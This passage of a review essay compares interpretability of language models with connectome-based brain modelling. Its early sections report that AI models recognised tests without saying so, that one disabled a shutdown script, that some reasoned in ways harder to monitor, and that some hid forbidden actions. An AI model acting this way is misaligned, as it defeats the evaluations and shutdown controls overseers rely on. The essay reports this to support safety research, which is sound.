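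Another tool describes activations in sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together, one to turn a list of activations into a description and the other to recover the activations from that description alone. When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release, these descriptions revealed cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but did not mention this in its output. Training rewards accurate recovery but does not directly reward true or readable descriptions, so the researchers confirmed their findings with other methods.

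Both tools show something like the intermediate results of a calculation, without the operations between them. They may show that the model has reached "Texas" but not how it got there from "Dallas". This does not explain the mechanism, but it can be enough for a reader to notice that a model has recognised that it is being tested.

### The full aim and the practical one

Researchers disagree about whether to keep trying for a complete account of a model's mechanism. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it had stopped trying. It would instead work directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and judge methods by their results on test tasks. The team was disappointed with progress on full reverse-engineering, including its own. Sparse autoencoders still made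 large errors that showed no sign of going away. Backup components made ablation experiments hard to interpret. Models that are readable by design seemed unlikely to become cheap enough to compete with the leading ones.

The DeepMind team's main example of the alternative was an Anthropic project. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0% because the model had become good at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activity on two contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with being tested, then subtracted that direction while the model worked. The rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method, which didn't require knowing how the model recognises a test. The DeepMind team notes that it is hard to be sure that such a change stops the model from recognising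 a test and doesn't cause the misaligned behaviour as a side effect.

In another case, the team investigated a model's behavior without looking inside it. While solving mathematics problems in a simulated computer, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the model's written reasoning suggested confusion about which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

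Leo Gao, the first author of OpenAI's study of weight-sparse transformers, has defended the full aim in a personal capacity. Gao compares practical methods to debugging a program by making it print a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and the resulting picture may be wrong. A proper debugger lets the programmer see at once which assumptions were mistaken, and Gao thinks knowing the mechanism would do the same for someone trying to tell whether a model is scheming. Future models may also differ greatly from today's, and someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of foreseeing when it will stop working.

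As evidence of progress, Gao points out that weight-sparse models need only about half a dozen channels and neurons for tasks roughly as difficult as the one with Mary and John, whereas each attention head in the circuit for that task has 64 channels. The comparison overstates the progress, as Gao partly concedes, because OpenAI trained the weight-sparse models to be readable, while the Mary and John circuit comes from GPT-2, which already existed. Gao hopes for a readable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, and expects that studying it would help researchers make a readable GPT-2. Every existing method still scores zero by the strictest measures of understanding, which Gao takes to mean that there is plenty of progress to measure, though it also shows that the goal is far away.

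One critic replied, much as Lillicrap and Kording had argued, that the goal is unattainable because no person could hold in mind all the detail that a capable model absorbs from the world. Gao's side could aim only to answer any specific question given enough time, but a certain answer would still require proof that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it. The critic saw little reason to call the project ambitious if approximate answers are good enough. Another commenter defended research that looks very limited now, arguing that ten more years and a great deal of AI labour might advance it.

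The DeepMind team regards full reverse-engineering as one bet among several and does not call for it to stop. Its members disagree about how much of the field should pursue basic science. A critic of the team's announcement objected that neither Newton nor Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be good for. The team accepts that undirected research sometimes leads to the largest discoveries, but thinks too many researchers already prefer it.

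Its case studies show that partial understanding can be useful, but not that it is enough for every purpose. To explain one incident, investigators need evidence only about that incident. To show that no prompt could trigger dangerous behaviour in a model, they would need to rule out every mechanism that could produce it. Practical methods don't attempt this. Full understanding of a model's mechanisms would make it possible, but researchers have so far achieved that only in very small networks.

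On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's team announced a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact, but over the past year had moved towards work likely to help with safety within 18 months and towards research that describes models at other levels. The announcement carries some weight because Lindsey had led the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most detailed attempt yet to trace a commercial model's computations.

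Lindsey's reasons are more about new needs than disappointment. DeepMind's researchers could explain the shutdown case because Gemini had written down its reasoning. Anthropic has since found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was representing when it acted, and they can't wait for a complete account of its mechanism.

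## Brains: from wiring diagrams to running simulations

Researchers who study a language model start with all its weights, but neuroscientists have to make the nearest equivalent, a connectome, which is a map of a brain's nerve cells and the synapses between them. To make one, they cut a brain into very thin slices, image each slice with an electron microscope and trace every nerve cell from slice to slice. If a connectome recorded everything that matters about a brain, someone could turn it into a simulation that behaves like the animal. Researchers have been trying to simulate a tiny worm since the 1990s, and in 2024 they had some success with a fruit fly.

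### What the worm's map leaves out

The worm *C. elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 nerve cells. John White and colleagues published its wiring in 1986, after 15 years of work. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues), the team's computer, with 64 kilobytes of memory, was too weak for the job, so they traced the cells with coloured pens on printed images. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections from nerve to muscle and 600 gap junctions, which are channels that let electric current pass directly between cells. The map combined pieces of five animals. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) notes that it had a major gap in the nerve cord along the worm's belly.

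Biologists have used the map to work out how particular circuits turn a sensation into a movement. For example, a cell called AVE makes many synapses onto another called AVA, and both take part in crawling backwards. But a synapse on the map doesn't show how one cell affects the other in a living worm.

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues measured those effects directly. They engineered worms whose nerve cells respond to a pulse of light and glow more brightly when active. They held each worm still, stimulated one cell for up to half a second, watched the other cells in the head for 30 seconds and then moved on to another. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of cells, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, or 6%, the second cell responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test.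 AVE activated AVA, as the wiring suggested.

Overall, though, the wiring predicted the responses poorly. Cells with a direct connection were more likely to affect each other than cells without one, but many directly connected pairs showed no effect. Since a signal can also take indirect routes, Randi and colleagues simulated how it should spread through the whole network, using the number of synapses as the strength of each connection. The predictions had an R² below 0, which means they were worse than predicting the average response for every pair. When the researchers adjusted the strengths to fit the measurements, without adding any connections, the agreement improved but was still poor.

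The images show where a synapse is, but they don't reliably show how strong it is or whether it excites or inhibits the next cell. Many cells can do both. The cell AFD, for example, has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY by releasing glutamate, but it excites AIY because it also releases another chemical. Experience and the animal's internal state change the strength of connections, and a map made from a dead animal cannot show those changes.

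Cells also send signals that bypass synapses. They release small proteins called neuropeptides, which drift through the tissue to any cell with the right receptor. A cell called RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, yet many cells responded when the researchers stimulated it. In mutant worms that release neuropeptides poorly, three of the strongest responses shrank or disappeared. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of cells that seem to communicate only this way. But even in the mutants, the wiring predicted the signals poorly, so neuropeptides account for only part of the mismatch.

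The engineered worms crawled at no more than a fifth of the usual speed, and the simulation relied on assumptions about timing and strength that may be wrong. Neither problem accounts for a case like RID. The atlas predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than either wiring-based model the researchers tried. However, it does not describe a mechanism, because it gives the total effect of one cell on another by every route without separating the steps in between.

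These gaps help to explain why simulating the worm has taken so long, even though it has only 302 nerve cells. OpenWorm, a volunteer project, began in 2011 with the complete wiring and a model of the worm's body. Researchers had measured only a few of the ion channels that shape the cells' electrical behaviour, so the project had to borrow values from other animals. Its worm can crawl, but it cannot follow a smell or learn. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model that includes feedback from the senses, moves in a realistic zigzag. Newer projects have more data. *CeDNe* (2025) combines the wiring with maps of gene activity, transmitters and neuropeptides, and *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) compares the responses of simulated cells with the measured atlas. But *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) still leaves out signals that bypass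 synapses.

### Maps of a fly brain and a piece of mouse cortex

In 2024 a consortium completed a map of a much larger brain, that of one adult female fruit fly. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) describes the map. Software traced the cells, and people in many laboratories, along with volunteers, corrected its mistakes. They sorted the cells into more than 8,400 types.

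| Map | Nerve cells | Synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Worm, 1986 | 302 | about 5,000 |
| Fruit fly larva, 2023 | 3,000 | 500,000 |
| Adult fruit fly, 2024 | 139,255 | 54.5 million |
| Cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, 2025 | about 120,000 | about 500 million |

A map of one animal's brain is useful only if other animals' brains are similar. When the consortium compared its map with an earlier one of part of another fly's brain, the number of cells of each type and the strong connections were largely the same. The main exception was the mushroom body, a region flies need for learning about smells, where the principal cells vary a lot between individuals.

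Unlike the fly map, the mouse data let researchers compare what a cell did with how it was connected. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (2025) describes how researchers recorded about 75,000 nerve cells while a mouse watched videos, then mapped the same piece of its brain. That piece is only about 0.2% of the mouse's brain. It contains more than 200,000 cells of all kinds, but people have corrected the tracing of only some of them.

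Zanichelli and colleagues report that current efforts aim to map ten cubic millimetres, or 2% to 3% of a mouse brain. They estimate that mapping the original worm cost $16,500 per nerve cell, and that recent work on zebrafish larvae cost about $100 per cell. At $100 each, mapping the roughly 100 million nerve cells of a mouse would cost $10 billion. Mouse nerve cells are also harder to trace because of their size and complicated shapes. Images of the whole mouse brain at a resolution of ten nanometres would take up about an exabyte, or a million terabytes.

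Computing power is less of a problem. By the same report's estimate, a simple simulation of a mouse brain needs about 10¹⁴ operations per second, which one modern graphics processor can perform, though the simulation would need several times that processor's memory. Researchers have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain on large groups of processors. These simulations tested feasibility using greatly simplified cells, and they could not reproduce the wiring of a real human brain because nobody has a human connectome.

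### Running the fly's wiring

The simplest way to turn a connectome into a simulation is to give every cell the same equations and let the wiring do the rest. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, did this with 127,400 cells from the fly map. Each cell has a voltage v and an input g, which change according to

dv/dt = (g − (v − V₀)) / T

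dg/dt = −g/τ.

V₀ is the resting voltage of −52 millivolts (mV), T is 20 milliseconds and τ is 5 milliseconds. Under the first equation, the voltage v moves towards V₀ + g, and under the second, the input g fades. When an upstream cell fires, it raises g by 0.275 mV for each synapse between the two cells if it is excitatory, and lowers g by the same amount if it is inhibitory. When v reaches −45 mV, the cell fires and v returns to V₀.

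Suppose an excitatory cell makes 100 synapses onto a resting cell. One spike raises g by 27.5 mV, but g fades faster than the voltage responds, so the voltage rises by only about 4.3 mV and the receiving cell does not fire. A second spike ten milliseconds later brings the total rise above the 7 mV needed to fire, and the cell fires.

Shiu and colleagues took all the constants from earlier research except the 0.275 mV. They chose that value so that sugar-sensing cells firing 100 times a second would drive MN9, a cell that helps to extend the fly's feeding tube, at about 80% of its maximum rate. Activating the sugar cells made MN9 fire in every simulation. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only one of 100 attempts, so the result depends on the real wiring.

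The model predicted which types of cell would make a fly extend its feeding tube. The researchers tested 106 types in living flies by switching them on with light. Ten of the 11 types that the model predicted would work did, as did four that it missed. The model was therefore right about 101 types (95%), but always predicting no effect would have been right about 92 (87%), so the ten hits are more impressive than the overall accuracy.

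Predicting something that nobody knew is a better test of the model. Taste cells called Ir94e respond to low concentrations of salt, and researchers had thought they helped attract flies to salt. The model predicted that these cells would suppress feeding, except when the sugar was very strong. Experiments confirmed both predictions. In all, Shiu and colleagues checked 164 predictions, and 91% were right. Excluding the large set of mostly inactive cell types, 84% were right.

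The simulation can also explain effects that would be puzzling from the map alone. Two groups of touch-sensitive cells in the antenna connect to aBN1, a cell that triggers grooming. The first group has 103 synapses onto aBN1 and the second has 78, but only the first strongly activated it in the model. Recordings from flies showed the same result. The researchers found three inhibitory cells that receive signals from the second group and connect to aBN1. When they silenced these three cells in the model, the second group could activate aBN1 too. They have not yet tested this in a fly, but it is the kind of prediction Craver expects from a mechanism.

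Most of the model's failures have plausible causes. Real cells often fire spontaneously, but the model's cells are silent until something activates them, so inhibiting a silent one has no effect. The model leaves out neuropeptides, and one of the cells it got wrong, Usnea, seems to need them. It also depends on guesses about transmitters. Glutamate can excite or inhibit cells in flies, and Shiu and colleagues assumed that it inhibits. When they assumed the opposite, the model no longer predicted that bitter tastes suppress feeding.

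Wiring worked well in the fly and badly in the worm, but the tests were very different. Randi and colleagues tested whether wiring could predict the size of the response in every pair of cells. Shiu and colleagues mostly tested whether it could predict if a cell mattered at all, in two well-studied pathways from sensation to movement, and they do not trust their model's exact firing rates. The difference may also be partly biological, since drifting neuropeptides could be especially effective in an animal as small as the worm. The fly result shows that wiring can be enough to answer some coarse questions, but it doesn't show how well the model would predict behaviour that depends on memory, hunger or mood.

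Some researchers analyse the wiring diagram without simulating the animal's behaviour. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, used the wiring of the fly's visual system to predict that six types of cell detect the orientation of edges and help the fly to see shapes. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (2024) calculated how activity should spread through the fly's brain and found that this activity is best described in terms of small, largely independent groups of cells. If that is right, researchers could study the groups one at a time, which would make the brain much easier to explain. They would still have to stimulate real cells to check the result, because the calculation starts from the wiring.

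### Training the values that the map omits

A network's task can supply some of the information that its wiring lacks. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled 45,669 cells and about 1.5 million connections in the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. They fixed the wiring but did not know how quickly each cell responds, what its resting voltage is or how strong each synapse is. They reduced these unknowns to 734 by giving all cells of the same type the same response speed and resting voltage, and all connections between the same two types the same strength per synapse.

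They found these numbers by training the model with the same kind of gradient descent that engineers use for artificial networks. They showed the model video clips, and a small extra network used the model's activity to estimate how each part of the scene was moving. This extra network received the activity from only one moment at a time, so it could not detect motion by itself. Training therefore had to make the simulated fly cells compare earlier and later images. The researchers used no recordings of brain activity.

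They trained 50 versions from different starting values and compared the results with 26 published studies of real flies. Researchers already knew whether each of 32 cell types responds to light getting brighter or darker, and the typical prediction of the ten best versions was right for all 32. The models also correctly predicted that cells called T4 and T5 respond to motion in a particular direction, while the cells that send them signals do not.

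They suggest a mechanism for this too. The type of T4 cell that responds to upward motion receives fast excitation from the middle of its patch of the visual field and slower inhibition from above. A bright edge moving up reaches the middle first, so the cell responds before the inhibition arrives. An edge moving down triggers the inhibition first, so the inhibition arrives in time to cancel the excitation from the middle. Experiments in flies support this account.

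Both the wiring and training on the task were necessary. A model with the right wiring but random values for the unknown numbers predicted responses to brightness well and responses to the direction of motion poorly. Trained models given only which types of cell connect, and not the individual connections, also did badly. The approach thus combines an explanation by principle, that this circuit is there to detect motion, with a detailed map of its parts.

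But even together, the wiring and the task did not always lead to the same mechanism. In some of the 50 versions, the T4 cells for upward motion responded to downward motion instead, because two of the cell types that feed them had swapped their preferences for light and dark. In others, they did not respond to direction at all. The correct versions performed the task best, with an average error of 5.297, but the reversed ones were close behind at 5.316. Without recordings from real flies, a researcher would have had to choose between them on a difference of less than half a per cent. A single recording from a T4 cell would have been enough to identify the correct version and the preferences of the two cell types that feed it.

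Lappalainen and colleagues suspected that the method works best when each cell connects to only a few others, because the network then has fewer ways to do the task. They tested this on artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, training a copy of each network that started with the same connections but not their strengths. The activity of neurons in the copy correlated with that of the original at 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed, but at only 0.38 when 80% did. When the copies were also given rough estimates of the strengths, the correlation stayed above 0.9 however many connections there were. Brains are sparsely connected, which favours the method, but researchers also need to know what a circuit is for, which they can reasonably guess for motion detection in a fly but much less easily for most of the cortex.

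### Digital twins of the mouse's visual cortex

Another kind of model, called a digital twin, is based on recordings of an animal's brain activity instead of its wiring. It is a network fitted to those recordings so that it predicts the brain's responses to new inputs. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) built one for the visual cortex of mice.

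The network's inputs are the video the mouse is watching, the position of its eyes, its running speed and the size of its pupils. One part of the network uses the eye position to calculate what the mouse actually saw, and another turns running speed and pupil size into a measure of how alert the animal is. A large central part, called the core, converts the outputs of these two parts into 512 features at each location in the scene. The last part predicts each nerve cell's activity by choosing one location and taking a weighted sum of the features there. Training adjusts all four parts to bring the predicted activity closer to the recorded activity.

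An hour of recording from one mouse is not much data for a large network, so the researchers trained one core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice, covering about 66,000 nerve cells. For each new mouse, they left the core unchanged and fitted only the other parts. This assumes that mice process what they see in much the same way, and the results suggest that they do.

The usual score is the correlation between predicted and recorded activity, divided by the highest correlation that a perfect model could reach given the noise. If noise limits a perfect model to 0.6 and the twin reaches 0.39, its score is 0.65. With the shared core, the twins needed less than 30 minutes of data from a new mouse to pass a median score of 0.65 on new natural videos, while models trained on that mouse alone needed more than an hour. The square of the score is roughly the share of the predictable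 variation that the model captures, so a model that scores 0.65 captures about 42% and leaves more than half unexplained.

More surprisingly, twins trained only on natural videos could predict responses to moving dots, patches of stripes and patterns of noise, which were unlike anything in the training data. For drifting stripes, 16 minutes of a new mouse's responses to video were enough for a score above 0.55. The researchers also used noise patterns to find the angle that each cell responds to most strongly, in both the mouse and its twin. Among the 11% of cells most selective for angle, the two results typically differed by 4°.

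The twin also contains some information about anatomy, although the researchers never trained it on any. From a cell's 512 weights, a simple classifier could identify its anatomical type (one of 11) 32% of the time, compared with 9% for guessing.

### Whether a good prediction explains anything

In *From Prediction to Understanding*, Serre and Pavlick (2025) use this twin as one of their main examples of a model that predicts well but does not yet explain. They accept that its weights partly match the anatomy, but say this does not reveal how cortical circuits compute. They worry that researchers will replace one black box, the brain, with another of "comparable complexity".

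They have reason to worry that accurate predictions may be a poor guide to mechanism. Another of their examples is Centaur, a language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. Critics found that it could sometimes predict well from patterns in earlier choices alone, with no information about the task. People cannot be deciding that way. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes a similar case from physics, in which Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated orbits that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. It predicted the planets' positions very accurately. But when they trained it further to give the forces between the bodies, its answers implied a different law of gravity for each sample of the data. As with the network that Hasson and colleagues fitted to a sine wave, predicting well did not require learning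 the simple rule that had produced the data.

The comparison with gravity may be unfair to digital twins in one respect. A short law governs orbits, and the transformer failed to learn it. If Lillicrap and Kording are right, the visual cortex may follow no comparably short law, and any accurate model of it would then have to be large. The orbit example still shows that researchers cannot tell from a model's accuracy alone whether they have found the mechanism.

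Zanichelli and colleagues similarly distinguish simulating a brain from emulating it. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs, while an emulation must produce them through the same internal causes. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it would probably invent one. By this standard, the digital twin is a simulation. The fly model of Shiu and colleagues is closer to an emulation because its cells and connections correspond to real ones, though it leaves out a great deal. None of the brain models that Zanichelli and colleagues rated scored highly on all ten criteria.

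In *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, Chirimuuta (2018) argues that the problem is more general, because more accurate models in this field tend to provide less understanding. Chirimuuta borrows a test from the philosopher Henk de Regt, who holds that scientists understand a theory when they can see roughly what follows from it without doing the exact calculation. An early method for reading intended arm movements from the motor cortex passes this test. It assumes that each cell has a favourite direction and fires less the further the movement is from it. The method represents each cell as an arrow in its favourite direction, longer the more the cell fires, and adds up the arrows. It is easy to see that if the cells that favour "right" fire more, the result will turn to the right. But the method also assumes that the favourite directions are evenly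 spread, which is false and makes its predictions worse. Later methods are more accurate but harder to follow.

The trade-off exists in that example, but it does not seem to be universal. The fly models make accurate predictions about particular cells, and someone who learns about the three inhibitory cells can see at once why a group of touch cells fails to trigger grooming. Those models are easier to understand than the twin partly because their parts correspond to cells that biologists can find and test. Chirimuuta's argument applies best to models that gain accuracy by adding parts that correspond to nothing in the brain.

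The best argument for digital twins is that researchers can run experiments on them that they can't run on an animal. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) describes testing each simulated cell with 10,000 pieces of natural images. At one image a second, that would take nearly three hours per cell in a mouse, and a recording session lasts about an hour. Researchers can then show the most informative images to a living mouse to check the result. They can also keep experimenting on the twin after the animal is dead. Mapping the cubic millimetre of cortex destroyed the tissue, but Wang and colleagues had already recorded enough to build a twin of it. With the help of this twin, whose workings nobody can read, *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (2025) found the compact rule that cells with similar responses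 to videos are more likely to connect, both within one visual area and between areas.

This defence is limited because, although an experimenter can show the twin any image, they cannot use it to find out what happens when one nerve cell stops influencing the others. Each simulated cell takes input from the core but sends nothing back, so deleting one changes no other cell's activity. The core affects all the simulated cells, but its units do not correspond to nerve cells. In the fly model, by contrast, Shiu and colleagues could silence 200 cells one at a time and see what each contributed. A twin is therefore good for discovering what cells respond to, but much less useful for working out how they produce those responses together.

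Serre and Pavlick want researchers to look for mechanisms in such models using mechanistic interpretability, and then test those mechanisms in animals. The Transmitter reports that one team has already trained a sparse autoencoder on a transformer fitted to brain recordings. An artificial network is easier to experiment on than a brain, but a mechanism found in one would begin as a how-possibly model of the cortex. The mouse data allow a more direct check, because the recordings and the wiring come from the same animal. Researchers could build a model with the mapped connections, as Lappalainen and colleagues did for the fly, and fit its unknown values to the recorded activity. They would first need to finish correcting the map, and even then many of the connections would lead to cells outside it.

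## Why full access to a system does not settle its mechanism

Researchers have complete data on language models and still can't explain most of what they do. Many neuroscientists think they mainly lack data, and that a complete map of a brain, with recordings from every cell, would let them work out how it processes information. The example of language models gives some reason to doubt this. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse-engineering a network into three steps: splitting it into parts, describing what each part does and checking the descriptions. Any of these steps can go wrong even with full access to the network. A method may give convincing results that have little to do with the mechanism, several mechanisms may fit the same evidence, and finding the right parts may take too much computation.

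### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

Neuroscientists can't check a method's account of a brain against a known correct one. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore tried the standard methods on a chip that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502, which was the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had already photographed the chip's silicon and traced 3,510 transistors and the wires between them. Jonas and Kording used this map to simulate the chip as it started up three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) and to record every transistor and wire at every moment.

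Any student of computer engineering can explain how such a chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it. The instruction might be to add the numbers in two registers, which are small stores on the chip. Circuits called adders do the sum. They are made of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. A good method should lead towards this account.

To imitate lesions, Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it permanently on, then checked whether each game still drew its first picture. All three games needed 1,560 of the transistors. Another 200 were necessary for two games, and 186 for only one. Calling some of these 186 "Donkey Kong transistors" would be a mistake, because no transistor on the chip is there for a particular game. They belong to general-purpose circuits, and a fault matters only if the game uses the broken function. Suppose a fault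 makes an adder lose carries. In binary, it still adds 5 and 2 correctly (101 + 010 = 111), but it gives 6 for 5 + 3 (101 + 011 = 110). A game that doesn't need the carry while starting up will still draw its first picture.

The other methods also found patterns that looked meaningful:

| Method | What it found | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | several "cell types" | there is only one physical type of transistor |
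| Recording single transistors | some respond strongly to the brightness of the last pixel drawn | none of the five examples deals directly with brightness |
| Averaging activity over a region | rhythms that resemble brain waves | the rhythms are a by-product of the computation |
| Checking whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | in Pitfall, no influence of the accumulator, which holds results, on the registers | the accumulator does affect the registers |
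| Summarising all activity as six patterns | some follow the chip's clock, and one follows the switch between reading and writing memory | both signals are real, but neither explains how the chip processes information |

Some of these results are true. The data do contain the clock signal, and the groups of transistors with similar connections partly match their functions. But nobody could work out from these results that the processor fetches instructions, decodes them and adds numbers. Jonas and Kording had all the data they could want, so they blame the methods.

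Chips are unlike brains, which is the obvious objection to the comparison. Jonas and Kording agree that brains are slower, do far more in parallel, have cells with many more inputs than a transistor, and evolved rather than being designed. They reply that many of these differences should make the chip easier to study, because it is small, has one type of part and no randomness, and experimenters can do anything they like to it.

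That is a good reply, but the chip is harder to study in one respect, because a processor is a general-purpose machine and the program that makes Donkey Kong different from Pitfall is stored outside it. Looking for the parts responsible for each game was therefore bound to fail. Jonas and Kording accept that a large mammal's brain is far more specialised than the chip, so lesions may reveal more there. Their simulation was also too slow for anyone to play the games, and they did not control the code that the chip was running. If they had made it repeat a single sum, the lesions would have been much more informative. They also say that knowing to look for adders would have helped. The fly researchers had advantages of this kind, because they chose a pathway whose input (sugar) and output (feeding) they already knew.

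### Networks that have learned nothing

Researchers can run a similar check on interpretability methods by applying them to a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so any sign of learning must come from the method or the data. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this check on models with up to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and spread. They then trained sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activity into features, on both the trained and the randomized models.

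To score the features, the researchers had a language model describe each one and then use the description to judge whether the right words in a passage were marked. In the largest model they tested, features from the random network scored about as well as those from the trained one. But when they gave every word a new random code each time it appeared, scores fell almost to chance.

This suggests that the features were readable in large part because of the text. Most words are rare, so the input to a language model is already sparse, and a random network seems to preserve that sparseness. A feature that is active only for the word "rabbit" is easy to describe, but the network could produce it without learning anything.

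Heap and colleagues found differences when they measured something else. In the trained model, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. In the random versions, features in later layers still responded to one or a few words. The usual scores also distinguished the trained model from the random versions more clearly in the smallest models. The autoencoders may therefore have succeeded on the trained model, but the usual score was not enough to establish whether they had.

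Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model alone and randomised the autoencoder. In one version, the direction of every feature stayed at its random starting value. In another, each direction could move, but only within about 37° of where it started. On Google's Gemma 2 2B and other models, the restricted autoencoders scored nearly as well as fully trained ones:

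| Test | Restricted | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the activity reconstructed | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| How well descriptions fit the features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted changes to what the model knows | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The version whose directions could move is less random than it sounds, because training can still change them a good deal within the 37° limit. A direction 37° from its starting point can have a learned component 0.6 times its length, whereas two random directions in this model typically overlap by only about 0.02. But if the features were the model's real parts, keeping each one close to a random direction ought to do more damage than it did.

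Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial data whose features they knew. They packed 3,200 features into lists of 100 numbers, with about 20 features active at a time and some much rarer than others. All four autoencoder designs reconstructed about 71% of the variation, but three found only 7% to 9% of the features, and the best found 43%. The autoencoders mainly found the most common features, which is a problem for anyone using them to look for rare and dangerous behaviour. Real models may pack their features less tightly, or may not have features of this kind at all, so these percentages may not apply to them.

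Tests based on a model's predictions, such as Goodfire's simulation test, are harder to pass by accident because a random network has no useful predictions to recover. But the restricted autoencoders did as well as the unrestricted ones at editing a model's knowledge, so experiments that intervene in a model also need a random baseline.

### Many circuits with the same rhythm

Even a sound method can leave several mechanisms that fit the evidence. The best-known example in neuroscience is a small group of nerve cells that controls muscles in the stomachs of lobsters and crabs. Three types of cell, called PD, LP and PY, fire bursts in a repeating sequence. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) asked how precisely synapse strengths must be set to produce this rhythm.

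They simulated a simplified circuit with three cells and seven synapses. Four of the synapses could have five different strengths, from nothing to 100 nanosiemens (nS, a unit of electrical conductance), and the other three could have six. The cells themselves came in five, five and six versions with different electrical properties. That makes

5⁴ × 6³ × 5 × 5 × 6 = 20,250,000

circuits, and Prinz and colleagues simulated all of them, which took several months on a cluster of computers.

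About 20% of the circuits produced bursts in the right order. The researchers then compared these with recordings from 99 real lobsters, using 15 measurements such as the length of a cycle and the gaps between bursts. In 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total, all 15 were within the normal range. These circuits included every possible combination of cells. Six of the seven synapses took every strength from zero to the maximum. The seventh, from LP to PY, was above 3 nS in only 0.1% of these circuits.

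To check whether the normal range was too wide, Prinz and colleagues picked one circuit with a medium-length cycle and looked for others that differed from it by less than 10% on every measurement. They found 633, and most synapse strengths still varied over the full range.

Because the settings compensate for one another, averaging them across animals can mislead. Suppose a circuit works whenever the strengths of two synapses multiply to about 10. One animal has strengths of 1 and 10, and another has 10 and 1. The average strengths are 5.5 and 5.5, which multiply to about 30, so a model built from them would not work, even though both animals' circuits do.

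The simulations show that different circuits could produce the same rhythm, but not that real lobsters' circuits differ this much. The model cells were simplified, and a real circuit must also keep working when hormones and other chemicals change its properties, which Prinz and colleagues say could rule out some of their solutions. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich question whether searching a database of models is a good way to settle the issue, and conclude that it remains open. But a later simulation had a similar result. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes model circuits with the same firing order and similar timing, in which seven of 15 settings varied over more than 94% of the allowed range.

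Researchers can deal with this in two ways. They can look for all the answers instead of one. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* does this by estimating which combinations of 31 settings fit the crab's version of the rhythm. Researchers can also disturb the circuit, because circuits that behave alike under normal conditions may react differently when disturbed. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* gives the example of injecting current into rhythmically firing cells, which shifts their timing and can reveal how strongly they are connected.

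### One network with several explanations

Someone who could measure every cell and synapse in one lobster would know which circuit that lobster has, and anyone with a trained network's weights already has the equivalent information about that network. But a complete list of settings does not yet explain how the system works, and the same list can support several explanations.

Take a network that computes "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, a and b, is 1. It has two hidden neurons. The first has the activation a + b, and the second has the activation a + b − 1, or 0 if that is negative. The output is the first minus twice the second:

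| a, b | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

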